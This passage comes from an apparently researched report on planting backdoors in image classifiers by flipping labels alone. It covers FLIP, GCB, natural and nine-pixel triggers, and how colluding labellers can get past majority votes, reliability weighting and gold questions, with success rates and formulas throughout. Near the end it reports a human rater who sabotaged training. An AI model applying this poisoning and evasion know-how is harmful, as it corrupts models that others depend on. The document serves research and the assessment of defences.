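Input size is often easy to guess, because customers tend to reuse public networks that have a few standard sizes. Wang and colleagues list five sizes for ResNet, a popular family of networks, and one for EfficientNet. Quiring and colleagues add that an outsider can work out the resizing settings by sending pictures to a finished model. This would help an attacker if the customer retrains the model regularly. The physical attack is much more demanding. In the experiments, the attacker had access to the customer's training pictures, whereas a supplier normally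 sees only their own.

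## Can labellers plant a backdoor by changing labels alone?

For years, customers who took their own photographs seemed safe from backdoors because no supplier could tamper with the images. Researchers knew that false labels could make a model less accurate or make it misclassify a particular picture. But a model with a backdoor has to learn to connect a trigger with an answer, and it was hard to see how it could do so if no training picture contained the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the belief that false labels alone can't plant a backdoor as still widespread.

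Some experiments supported the view that changing labels alone cannot plant a backdoor. In knowledge distillation, a new "student" model trains on clean pictures labelled by an existing "teacher" model. When Jha and colleagues used a teacher with a backdoor that worked more than 99% of the time, the backdoor worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. A backdoored teacher answers normally when there is no trigger, so its labels for clean pictures contained nothing that could teach the student the backdoor.

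Labellers can plant a backdoor by changing labels alone, in two ways. They can use something that already appears in ordinary photographs, such as a pencil on a table, as the trigger. They can also choose false labels that push a model towards a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the training pictures.

### Relabelling pictures that already contain the trigger

In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked multi-label models, which list everything they recognise in a picture. The trigger is a combination of objects. For example, an attacker could delete "traffic light" from the labels of every training picture that shows a person, a car and a traffic light. The trained model then tends to overlook traffic lights in scenes with people and cars, but still reports them elsewhere. The same method can make a model report a truck that isn't there, or mistake a car for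 a truck.

The attacker has to choose the combination carefully. MS-COCO, one of the collections in the study, has 80 categories and therefore 2⁸⁰ possible combinations. Chen and colleagues kept only short ones that appeared in a suitable number of pictures, then picked one that could do serious harm. Short combinations worked better. The researchers think this is because pictures with only some of the trigger objects keep their correct labels, so the model learns the correct labels from them, and a longer combination has more of these pictures.

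On MS-COCO, the attacker changed the labels of 1.5% of the pictures. Two types of backdoored model then missed the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of the test pictures containing the trigger. These figures cover only pictures that a clean model had labelled correctly, so they leave out most ordinary mistakes. Mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for multi-label models, fell by half a point or less. A missing "traffic light" label could also pass for an oversight more easily than a truck labelled "deer". However, the attacker in this study is an entire labelling company that can change the labels of any picture.

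Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, applied a similar idea to models that give each picture one label. In their example, relabelling every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger. To help other researchers study physical triggers without photographing thousands of objects together, they searched two public image collections for pictures that could be reused this way.

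They represented each collection as a network, linking two kinds of objects whenever they appeared in the same picture. An object with many strong links was a candidate trigger. For each trigger, they selected classes that often appeared with it but rarely with each other, because a model might otherwise connect the false label with the wrong object. In one dataset, the trigger was a pair of jeans, and the classes included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses.

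With a fifth of the training pictures relabelled, models gave the attacker's chosen label to 68% of test pictures that contained the trigger. Their accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 72%, compared with 79% without the attack. When the researchers skipped the step that separated overlapping classes, the attack's success rate was 63% and accuracy on trigger-free pictures was 58%. The experiment shows that everyday objects can work as triggers, but a customer might well notice the seven-point drop in accuracy. The researchers also chose which classes and pictures went into each dataset, which a labeller can't do.

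### A rule about nine pixels

Relabelling pictures by object ties the number of false labels to how often the object appears. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* avoids this by giving every picture a score and relabelling those with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, the score depends only on the nine pixels in the bottom-right corner:

score(*x*) = Σ *k*ₚ (*R*ₚ + *G*ₚ + *B*ₚ).

The sum runs over the nine pixels *p*. *R*ₚ, *G*ₚ and *B*ₚ are a pixel's colour values, and *k*ₚ is a weight that the attacker can choose at random. The attacker ranks the 50,000 training pictures and labels the top 5% "frog". The attacker keeps the rule simple so that a model will learn it easily. The relabelled pictures come from all the other classes, so the wrong labels don't point to a single suspicious pair of classes, such as trucks and deer.

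After training, some new pictures score highly by chance. The attacker can raise any other picture's score by slightly changing the nine pixels. A ResNet-20, a small image network, classified 89.9% of the naturally high-scoring pictures as frogs, but only 48.2% of the altered ones. With a different type of network, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. The researchers put the baseline for both rates at about 10%.

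The high success rate on natural triggers is a problem for the attacker. About 5% of ordinary pictures should score as highly as the relabelled ones, and if the model classifies nine in ten of those as frogs, that alone lowers its clean accuracy by around four points. The researchers also warn that elaborate data augmentation could disrupt the pattern, which seems likely because cropping or flipping a picture puts different pixels in the corner.

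### FLIP: choosing the trigger first

Jha and colleagues call their attack FLIP, short for Flipping Labels to Inject Poison. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a faint wave across the picture, and FLIP then calculates which labels to change.

Training a model on truck pictures overlaid with a wave pattern and labelled "deer" shifts its parameters towards a backdoor. FLIP looks for false labels that make training on clean pictures shift the parameters in nearly the same direction. The attack that used altered koala pictures to plant a tennis-ball trigger relies on a similar idea, but FLIP changes only the labels.

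The attacker first trains an "expert" model on a conventionally poisoned dataset. For the truck-to-deer attack, that dataset is CIFAR-10 plus a triggered copy of each of its 5,000 truck images, labelled "deer". The attacker saves the expert's parameters at many points during training. The customer never receives the expert, which the attacker uses only as a record of how a backdoored model trains.

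The attacker then gives every clean picture a soft label, which spreads the probability over all ten classes instead of choosing one. Starting from saved parameters *θ*ₖ, the attacker tries two separate training steps. One uses a batch that includes triggered pictures and leads to *θ*ₖ₊₁. The other uses clean versions of the same pictures with their soft labels and leads to *φ*ₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to reduce the loss

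*L* = ‖*θ*ₖ₊₁ − *φ*ₖ₊₁‖² / ‖*θ*ₖ₊₁ − *θ*ₖ‖².

The loss is 0 if both steps end in the same place, and 1 if the clean batch doesn't move the parameters at all. Dividing by the squared length of the expert's step stops the large steps early in training from dominating the result. If the loss were 0 at every step, training on clean pictures with these soft labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, so the two models diverge.

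A labeller has to choose one class, so the attacker finally turns the soft labels into ordinary ones. Each picture has a number *ℓ* for every class, which is higher when its soft label favours that class. The picture's score is

*s* = (largest *ℓ* among the wrong classes) − (*ℓ* for the correct class).

The attacker relabels each of the highest-scoring pictures with the wrong class favoured for that picture. The number of changed labels, or flips, sets the strength of the attack. The table shows results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs. The clean accuracy is for the wave trigger.

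| Labels flipped, of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Attack success: faint wave | Attack success: patches in four corners | Attack success: three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

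With 1,000 flipped labels, the wave backdoor works almost every time and clean accuracy falls by 1.7 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives the drop as 1.8%, which matches the loss relative to the original accuracy.) The attack remains weak with a three-pixel trigger.

The choice of pictures matters far more than the number of false labels. When Jha and colleagues labelled 1,000 randomly chosen trucks "deer", the attack succeeded 16.2% of the time. Choosing the pictures that most resembled the wave pattern used as the trigger raised the success rate only to 17.9%. Both methods needed 5,000 false labels to reach about 95%, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to about 83%.

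However, any person who looked at the pictures beside their labels would see FLIP's false ones. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels they counted in the truck-to-deer attack were on trucks, about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. Most of the new labels were "deer", although the method doesn't require this.

Dey and Islam also repeated the attack on three other pairs of classes, using 1,500 flips each time, and it succeeded between 94% and 99% of the time. The success rate was only 32.4% with a patch in one corner, but this doesn't contradict Jha and colleagues' result, because they used patches in all four corners.

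### Attacking an unfamiliar model

An attacker outside the customer's company may not know which network the customer will train. Jha and colleagues tested whether the attack still works in that case by calculating the false labels with one network and training another on them. Labels made for a ResNet-32 gave an attack success rate of 86.9% on the larger ResNet-18 with 1,000 flips, and 98.0% with 1,500. Labels made for the ResNet-18 gave lower rates of 81.2% and 82.4%. Changing the training algorithm as well didn't stop the attack.

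The attack's success depended more on the customer's network than on whether the attacker had used the same one. On VGG-19, an older and much larger design, 1,000 label flips succeeded about 48% of the time either way. In a more extreme test, the customer retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model, and 1,500 flips made using a small ResNet succeeded 40% of the time.

The attack was also weaker on harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its success rate levelled off below 60%. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 flipped labels gave a success rate of 99.4% when the trigger had to work only on trucks, but 88.9% when it had to work on every class.

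An attacker needs little computing power. The main experiments used 50 expert models, but a single expert gave 98.0% with 1,000 flipped labels. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could train one expert and calculate the labels in just under an hour on one graphics processor.

FLIP can also be used in knowledge distillation, where a dishonest teacher can supply soft labels directly, without rounding them. This gave a ResNet-18 student a backdoor that worked 98.7% of the time. Ordinary labellers can't submit soft labels, but a customer who lets someone else's model do part of the labelling might accept them.

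### A rarer feature and fewer false labels

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the damage to clean accuracy. Their attack, GCB, again uses features that already exist in the pictures, but they trained a system to find one that a model could learn from very few examples. They presented the attack at the AAAI conference in 2026.

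The system has three networks. A generator takes a picture and makes two versions, one with a candidate feature and one without. A second network is trained to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic pictures. A third, the recogniser, is trained to tell the two versions apart, which rewards the generator for making them easy to separate. All three also receive the picture's correct class, to encourage a feature that varies within each class, such as background colour.

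The attacker then applies the recogniser to the real training pictures and scores each one as *Q*(1) − *Q*(0), where *Q*(1) is the probability that the picture has the feature and *Q*(0) the probability that it doesn't. The attacker relabels the pictures with the highest scores as the chosen class. To use the backdoor, the attacker passes a new picture through the generator, which adds the feature.

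Xu and colleagues give a lower limit on how often this should work:

attack success rate ≥ 1 − *δ* − *ε*.

Here *δ* is how often the trained model fails to give the attacker's answer for real pictures like the relabelled ones, and *ε* measures how far the generator's pictures differ from them. If *δ* were 2% and *ε* 5%, the attack would succeed at least 93% of the time. The generator's pictures have to resemble the relabelled ones, because otherwise *ε* is large and the limit guarantees little.

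On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or about 225 images, gave an attack success rate of 97.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. FLIP needed 1,000 images for a similar result. Relabelling 0.1%, or roughly 50 images, still gave a success rate of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

GCB is also less conspicuous than Chen and colleagues' attack. When 5% of the pictures in a multi-label collection were relabelled, Chen's attack succeeded 87.5% of the time and GCB 67.5%, but average precision on the attacked category was only 74.8% under Chen's attack, compared with 93.5% under GCB. The small loss in overall accuracy under Chen's attack can therefore coincide with a large loss on the category the attacker chose.

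Xu and colleagues report much worse results for FLIP than its inventors, Jha and colleagues, did. In their tests, earlier attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 reduced clean accuracy by more than five points. FLIP also depended heavily on the attacker knowing the customer's network. Xu and colleagues required the trigger to work on every class and used a different network, which may explain part of the gap. But Jha and colleagues' every-class version reduced clean accuracy by only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam's results support the original figures for attacks on one class when the attacker knows the network, but don't settle the disagreement about networks the attacker doesn't know.

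GCB reduces accuracy less than FLIP, but it also gives the attacker less freedom. With FLIP, an attacker can choose patches as the trigger in advance, and could in principle stick them on a real truck. GCB generates the trigger itself, and the attacker has to process the whole picture digitally before it reaches the model. In the experiments, the generator also received each test picture's correct class. An attacker who took the picture would normally know the class, but one automating the attack on other people's pictures would have to guess it.

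### What a labeller can see and change

FLIP's full-strength results assume an attacker who can see every picture and change any label, but a labeller sees and labels only some of the pictures. FLIP ranks pictures across the whole training set, so the best ones to mislabel may go to other labellers.

Jha and colleagues measured part of this problem by giving the attacker a random share of CIFAR-10, as if the customer had sent out only that part for labelling. The customer still trained on the full set.

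| Share of the pictures given to the attacker | Attack success with 1,000 flips | Attack success with 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

At 20%, the attack has almost disappeared, though the researchers describe the decline as graceful. It does no better than labelling 1,000 random trucks "deer". One likely reason is that a fifth of the dataset contains only about 1,000 trucks, which leaves little to choose from. Even this share would be large for one person, since labelling 10,000 pictures at 200 a day takes 50 days. A group of accounts that together handled 40% of the job would be much more dangerous, at least if each picture had only one label. With several labellers per picture, the others would outvote some of the false labels.

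When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training set, GCB succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% and 1.3% for FLIP. Ten people who split a job equally would each have a 10% share, so this result is the strongest evidence that a single labeller could plant a backdoor.

The result is also surprising, because the remaining 90% of the pictures should contain about nine times as many examples of the same feature, all correctly labelled. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* warns that such counterexamples weaken a backdoor. The backdoor may still work because the generator adds the feature more strongly than it appears in most real pictures, so few correct labels contradict it directly. Xu and colleagues describe the trigger in the training pictures as different from the one they use later, but showing that this difference explains the result would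 take a separate experiment.

Nobody seems to have tested the other attacks with an attacker who controls only some of the labels. If one labeller in ten deletes "traffic light" whenever a person and a car are present, the other nine will keep it, and the model may learn to recognise traffic lights anyway. The pencil and nine-pixel attacks face the same difficulty. The published success rates for these attacks therefore apply to someone who controls all the labels, such as a labelling company or an intruder in its systems.

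A single labeller would gain little from knowing the whole dataset in advance, as an attacker might with a public collection. A labeller given a random tenth of the pictures would receive only about 100 of the 1,000 best ones to flip. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the 100 highest-scoring pictures, the attack succeeded 5.5% of the time, so flipping a random 100 of the top 1,000 would probably achieve little. But an attacker could recalculate which labels to flip after seeing which pictures had arrived.

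*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) uses a threat model that fits such an attacker better. The attacker can access only a fraction of the labels and can flip only a limited share of those. The paper lists control over some of a platform's workers as a realistic case. However, it studies general damage to the trained model, not backdoors, and its attacker chooses new flips during every round of training, whereas labellers normally finish before training begins.

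Timing is a further obstacle on platforms that show one picture at a time. FLIP has to compare pictures before choosing which labels to change, but a labeller may have to label the first picture before seeing the second. The nine-pixel rule and GCB's recogniser might suit these platforms better because, once the attacker has prepared the rule or recogniser, it can score each picture individually. The published experiments gave the attacker their whole share of pictures at once, and it is unknown how well the attacks would work if pictures had to be labelled strictly one at a time.

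## How much protection comes from giving each item to several labellers?

A majority vote of three labellers works well against honest mistakes, which rarely coincide. But colluders can agree on their answers in advance, and two of them are enough to win the vote.

### Colluding accounts and the vote

Suppose an attacker controls a share *a* of the accounts on a job and wants false labels on 1,000 photographs. The platform assigns photographs at random, honest labellers are always right, and every hostile account that receives one of the 1,000 gives the agreed false answer. The chance that at least two of a photograph's three labellers are hostile is

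3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 false labels survive on average.

| Hostile share of accounts | One labeller per photograph | Three labellers | Five labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 | 163 |
| 40% | 400 | 352 | 317 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Voting protects best against small groups of attackers. When attackers make up 10% of labellers, a three-way vote removes 72 of the 100 false labels that would get through with one labeller per photograph. At 30% it removes 84 of 300, and at 50% it removes none.

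FLIP was weak even with 150 false labels, so 28 are far too few. The 216 that survive at 30% might do some damage, but probably less than 216 well-chosen ones, because they would be a random part of the attacker's list rather than the highest-scoring pictures on it.

An attacker can compensate by targeting more photographs. With 30% of the accounts, targeting about 4,600 photographs would yield 1,000 false labels. Each hostile account would mislabel 9% of a batch of 50,000, making it about as accurate as an honest labeller who is right 90% of the time. With 10% of the accounts, the attacker would need to target about 36,000 photographs, and an ordinary gold test would catch accounts that lie that often.

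Honest mistakes also help the attacker. If honest labellers are right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, a lone hostile account can get its false label accepted whenever either of the other two labellers makes a mistake. About 95 of the 1,000 photographs would then get the false label if 10% of accounts were hostile, and about 309 if 30% were. With ten classes, the honest mistakes would be spread across different wrong labels, so the true figures would be lower.

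Customers can also request extra labels only when the first labellers disagree. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each sample went to two labellers, then to two more if those disagreed, and to another two if fewer than three of the four agreed. If honest labellers are always right, this scheme would let through about 12 of the 1,000 false labels when 10% of labellers collude and 144 when 30% do, using an average of 2.4 and 3.2 labels per item respectively. Most of these would get through because the first two labellers were both colluders, and their agreement ended the process.

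### What breaks the calculation

In the calculation, *a* is the share of answers that come from hostile accounts, which can be much larger than the hostile share of accounts. Checco and colleagues note that a few prolific workers typically do much of the work on a job. A few hostile accounts that work long hours could therefore cast a disproportionate share of the votes.

One person may also run many accounts. Sending each item to three accounts stops any one account from outvoting the others, but it gives no protection when all three have the same owner. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-10 pictures that 747 Mechanical Turk workers relabelled. Ten per cent of a crowd that size is about 75 accounts. Recruiting 75 colluders would be difficult, but one person might open 75 accounts without difficulty if the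 platform checks identities poorly.

Assignment may not be random either. Some platforms hand out whole pages of items. If the same three people label everything on a page, the average number of surviving false labels stays the same, but colluders who hold two of the three places can outvote the third labeller on every target on that page.

The largest departure comes when labellers choose their own tasks, because colluders can then choose the same ones. If two hostile accounts label each of the 1,000 photographs, every false label they agree on wins the three-way vote, however small *a* is.

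Colluders who confer before answering could also lie only where they hold a majority. This would not let them mislabel more photographs, but it would make them harder to detect. In the basic calculation at 10%, a lone hostile account is outvoted two to one on 243 of the 1,000 photographs, and a customer who looked for repeated dissent might notice. Colluders who lie only when they have a majority avoid being outvoted in this way.

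### Weighting labellers by reliability

Some aggregation methods, including Ground Truth's, give reliable labellers more weight. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. One entry, for example, is the share of trucks that this labeller calls "deer". Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the method works towards them in steps:

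1. Turn the votes on each item into probabilities. Two votes for "truck" and one for "deer" give two-thirds and one-third.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate each labeller's confusion matrix and how common each class is.
3. Recalculate every item's probabilities from the confusion matrices. The probability of class *k* is proportional to *pₖ* × Π*ⱼ* *r*ⱼ(*k*), where *pₖ* is how common the class is and *r*ⱼ(*k*) is how often labeller *j* gives the answer they gave when the true class is *k*.
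4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The separate entries for each pair of classes help when an attack concentrates on one pair. Suppose colluders call 1,000 of 5,000 trucks "deer" and label everything else correctly. Once the method has learned this, it treats a colluder's "deer" as only five times as likely for a deer as for a truck. An honest labeller who is right 90% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other nine classes, says "truck" 81 times as often for a truck as for a deer. Two colluders who say "deer" give combined odds of only 25 to 1, so one honest labeller who says "truck" outweighs them.

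The nine-pixel attack spreads its false labels more thinly, relabelling about 5% of the pictures in every other class as "frog". A colluder's "frog" is then 20 times as likely for a real frog as for a truck, and two colluders who call a truck a frog outweigh the honest labeller by 400 to 81. The method also has to learn these rates from votes that include the colluders' own. Whenever the colluders win a vote, it starts by treating their false label as correct and the honest one as a mistake. The published label-only attacks altered finished label files, so no experiment has tested this arithmetic.

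Weighting labellers by reliability doesn't always improve on majority voting, even with ordinary labellers. Wullschleger and colleagues compared Dawid and Skene's weighting method with majority voting using F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. On the CIFAR-10 labels, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.908 and majority voting 0.912. On Dopanim, an image collection with 15 classes, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.843 and majority voting 0.812.

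Giving each item to several labellers helps more when some labellers are hostile in a crude way. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with twelve labellers, two of them hostile. With three labels per item, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the two hostile labellers with mediocre ones raised three-label accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for majority voting but only 0.5 for Dawid and Skene's method, which had already offset most of the harm.

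Those hostile labellers were wrong more often than chance, which made them easy to identify. On yes-or-no questions, a labeller who is nearly always wrong is useful because the method can reverse their answers.

Other simulations found limits to this protection. In *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until about 35% of labellers were hostile, though their results became more erratic. A simpler weighted vote did worse than plain majority voting once about 30% were hostile. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) compared a new, purpose-built method with earlier ones on 17 public datasets, and only the new method coped when about half of the labellers were corrupted.

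These methods cope less well with collusion than with scattered sabotage, because many of them, including majority voting, rely on labellers making mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that colluding labellers can be especially harmful to such methods.

### Hostile accounts that earn trust

Accounts that answer most items honestly can gain extra weight for their false answers. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) built an attack on Dawid and Skene's method that exploits this weakness. The hostile accounts agree with honest labellers on items where they have little chance of changing the result, and lie on items where they can change it.

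Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, applied the idea to tasks where labellers give a number instead of choosing a class. One of the two aggregation methods they attacked, CRH, takes a weighted average of the answers. It sets each labeller's weight to

log(everyone's total squared distance from the averages / this labeller's total squared distance),

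so people who stay close to the consensus count for more. CRH alternates between updating the averages and updating the weights, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

The attacker adds accounts, chooses some target items and searches for the false values that would move their averages furthest, by repeatedly running the aggregation and adjusting the values. If the attacker can hardly move a target's average, the hostile accounts answer that item like everyone else, which raises those accounts' weight on the remaining targets. When 20% of accounts were hostile, the hostile accounts ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

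In one test, 38 people had scored the emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text. The attacker targeted 60 of the texts and added four hostile accounts, 10% of the total. The average squared error on the targets was 93.69. Its square root is 9.7, so the attack typically moved a text's score by only about ten points out of a possible 200. This attacker knew every honest answer, and the attack was weaker when the attacker saw only some of them.

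Fang and colleagues tested two defences. One sorts the answers to each item by size, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the labellers whose absence would change the results most. Removal worked better, but the customer has to know that an attack is under way and how many accounts are hostile. Both defences reduced the error but could still fail when a large share of accounts was hostile.

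Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, offer some theoretical support for ignoring extreme answers. They show that for yes-or-no questions with at most *k* hostile experts, the best forecast under one common measure of error comes from dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the rest. This holds only while the hostile share stays below a limit that depends on how well informed the honest experts are. In this model, the worst-case loss depends on the hostile share, not the total number of experts, so hiring twice as many labellers doesn't reduce it if twice as many are hostile.

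Among these studies, the strongest attack on class labels is SubPac, from *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker doesn't know which aggregation method the platform uses, so they practise on a substitute such as Dawid and Skene's. They choose to label items on which honest labellers disagree, because a few extra votes can change the result there without making the hostile accounts look unreliable.

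The researchers added five hostile accounts to each of four text datasets, with each account labelling half of the items. They measured how many correct labels became wrong, averaging over eight aggregation methods and two substitutes. The hostile share of labels in the table is calculated from that set-up.

| Task | Honest labels per item | Hostile share of accounts | Hostile share of labels | Correct labels that became wrong |
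|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of company reviews | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two products are the same | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

In the product task, hostile accounts were under 3% of the total but supplied nearly half of all the labels, because each one labelled thousands of items while the average honest account labelled 142. Their low share of accounts therefore makes the attack look more efficient than it was. A limit on items per account would have blocked most of those labels.

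The hostile accounts also took a simulated gold test of ten questions. They averaged between 74% and 91%, compared with 79% to 84% for honest workers. The researchers conclude that hostile accounts appear more able than honest ones, but the hostile accounts scored higher on only two of the four datasets. Even the lower scores would usually be enough to pass, since the default pass mark was 70% on Figure Eight, a labelling platform that Checco and colleagues studied.

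SubPac's main experiments assume that the attacker can see the honest labellers' answers, which platforms normally hide. The attack also overturns whichever labels are easiest to overturn, while a backdoor needs false labels on particular items, which may be clear pictures of trucks on which every honest labeller agrees. Neither Fang and colleagues nor the SubPac paper trained a model on the damaged labels, so their results show how far colluders can corrupt a dataset but not whether a backdoor would survive aggregation. The SubPac paper leaves defences to future work.

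### Recognising the gold questions

Gold questions can catch accounts that lie often, unless labellers work out which questions are gold by comparing what they see. Checco and colleagues tested a method that does this by looking for repeated questions. Every labeller has to answer part of the small gold set, while an ordinary item goes to only a few people, so a question that many labellers see is probably gold.

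The researchers calculated how quickly this would work on a job with 2,000 ordinary items, 100 gold questions and three labellers per item. If everyone took part, the group would recognise a gold question more than 99.9% of the time once 50 people had started the job. The researchers then replayed the records of a real job with 336 workers, assuming each worker answered carefully only when the group had identified a question as gold. With 4.4% gold questions, the simulated workers eventually needed about a fifth of the usual time and still scored above 70% on the gold questions. If only a tenth of the workers had taken part, they would have saved almost no time.

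To see how people would use such information, the researchers gave 244 workers a set of clothing reviews and asked whether each one mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers had a browser tool that marked every gold question, some had one that missed a third of them and marked another third with low confidence, and some had no tool. The researchers controlled the marks, so the experiment tested how people behave, not whether pooling works.

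The workers with accurate marks averaged 87.3% accuracy per page, compared with 79.4% for workers without the tool, and took about the same total time. They spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, in which they were still learning whether to trust the tool, they got 92.3% of ordinary questions right, compared with 63.6% for workers without it. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. The unreliable marks made no measurable difference to accuracy or time.

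Those workers only wanted to keep their scores up. An attacker could use the same knowledge to answer every gold question correctly and mislabel any other item. In the earlier example with 10% hostile accounts, the gold test ruled out a list of 36,000 targets, but it would not rule one out for this attacker. The hostile accounts would still disagree with honest labellers on most of the batch, and reliability weighting should detect that.

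A larger set of gold questions makes each one harder to recognise, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Showing the least-used gold questions first barely helped. Employing fewer people for longer should help more. Each person sees a given gold question only once, so with fewer people each question is repeated less often.

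### When most labellers are hostile

Voting can't work once most of the labellers collude, but a customer who can check some items personally may still recover good data, as Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. In their model, raters score the quality of items, and the customer wants to pick out the best share *β* of the items. At least a share *α* of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude and know everything the reliable ones do.

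Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster that contains at least a share *α* of the crowd. At most 1/*α* separate clusters can be that large. The customer rates a few items and keeps the cluster that best fits those ratings. Without these ratings, the task is impossible when *α* is below one half, because hostile raters could behave exactly like reliable ones who ranked the items differently, and nothing in the crowd's ratings would show which group was honest.

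The customer's selection will be at most *ε* worse in average quality than the true best items, with 99% probability, if each rater scores on the order of

1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴)

items and the customer scores on the order of

log(1/*αβε*)/(*βε*²).

Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. The theorem assumes that items are assigned to raters at random, that the reliable raters make errors independently of each other, and that they broadly agree with the customer about which items are better.

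The guarantee concerns average quality, which is a problem for anyone worried about backdoors. Suppose raters review 50,000 finished labels, of which 2% are false, and the customer wants to cut that share to 1%. With 30% of the raters reliable, *β* = 0.98 and *ε* = 0.01, the formula gives about 59,000 checks by the customer, more than there are labels, even before including its unspecified constant. The researchers show that, in general, the customer can't do much less checking than this. The result is much more useful for removing large amounts of bad data than for finding a thousand false labels among 50,000.

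The method in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) needs far fewer checks because it assumes more about the honest labellers. If some labellers are perfect and the rest answer arbitrarily, a customer can learn an accurate classifier with at most 2/*α* trusted answers, where *α* is the share of perfect labellers. That is at most 20 answers when the share is 10%, and a single answer is enough when it is 40%. The customer has to draw labellers at random from a large pool and let the learning algorithm decide what to ask next. The family of possible classifiers must also include one that is always right. The requirement that some labellers be perfect is harder to meet, given how often individual workers mislabelled CIFAR-10.

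*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows honest labellers to make mistakes, even when most labellers are hostile. It again uses a few trusted answers, but its result covers only classifiers that compare a quantity with a threshold.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that a customer can identify all the good labellers when none is perfect. At least half of the labellers must be good, meaning that they are wrong on at most a share *ε* of items, and the bad ones must be wrong at least four times as often. If honest labellers are wrong 10% of the time, someone who lies about 2% of the photographs and labels the rest correctly counts as good under this definition.

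## What has gone wrong on labelling platforms outside the laboratory?

None of the incidents described here involved a backdoor traced to a labelling platform. The journalists and researchers who uncovered them were investigating fraud, leaks and poor data, so a documented case may exist elsewhere.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger, so the customer may never find out. A customer who did would still have to trace the problem to particular labels and accounts, and might prefer not to publish it. Nobody knows how likely a backdoor is to become public, but if the chance were 5% for each one, the chance of hearing about none would be 36% with 20 backdoors (0.95²⁰) and 0.6% with 100. In that case, the lack of reports would be evidence against very widespread attacks but not against a few.

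It is also possible that nobody has tried. Most of the people who cheated in the incidents below seem to have wanted the pay, and a backdoor would have earned them nothing extra. But some of them got past checks that an attacker would also have to pass.

### A contractor who chose the worst answers

Of these incidents, the closest to deliberate poisoning involves an anonymous contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that the contractor sometimes rated model outputs at random and sometimes chose the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

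There is no known effect on any model, and nothing in the account suggests a trigger. Gold questions and comparisons with other raters should catch anyone who often picks bad answers. Still, if the account is true, at least one person with ordinary access was willing to poison training data.

### Accounts for sale

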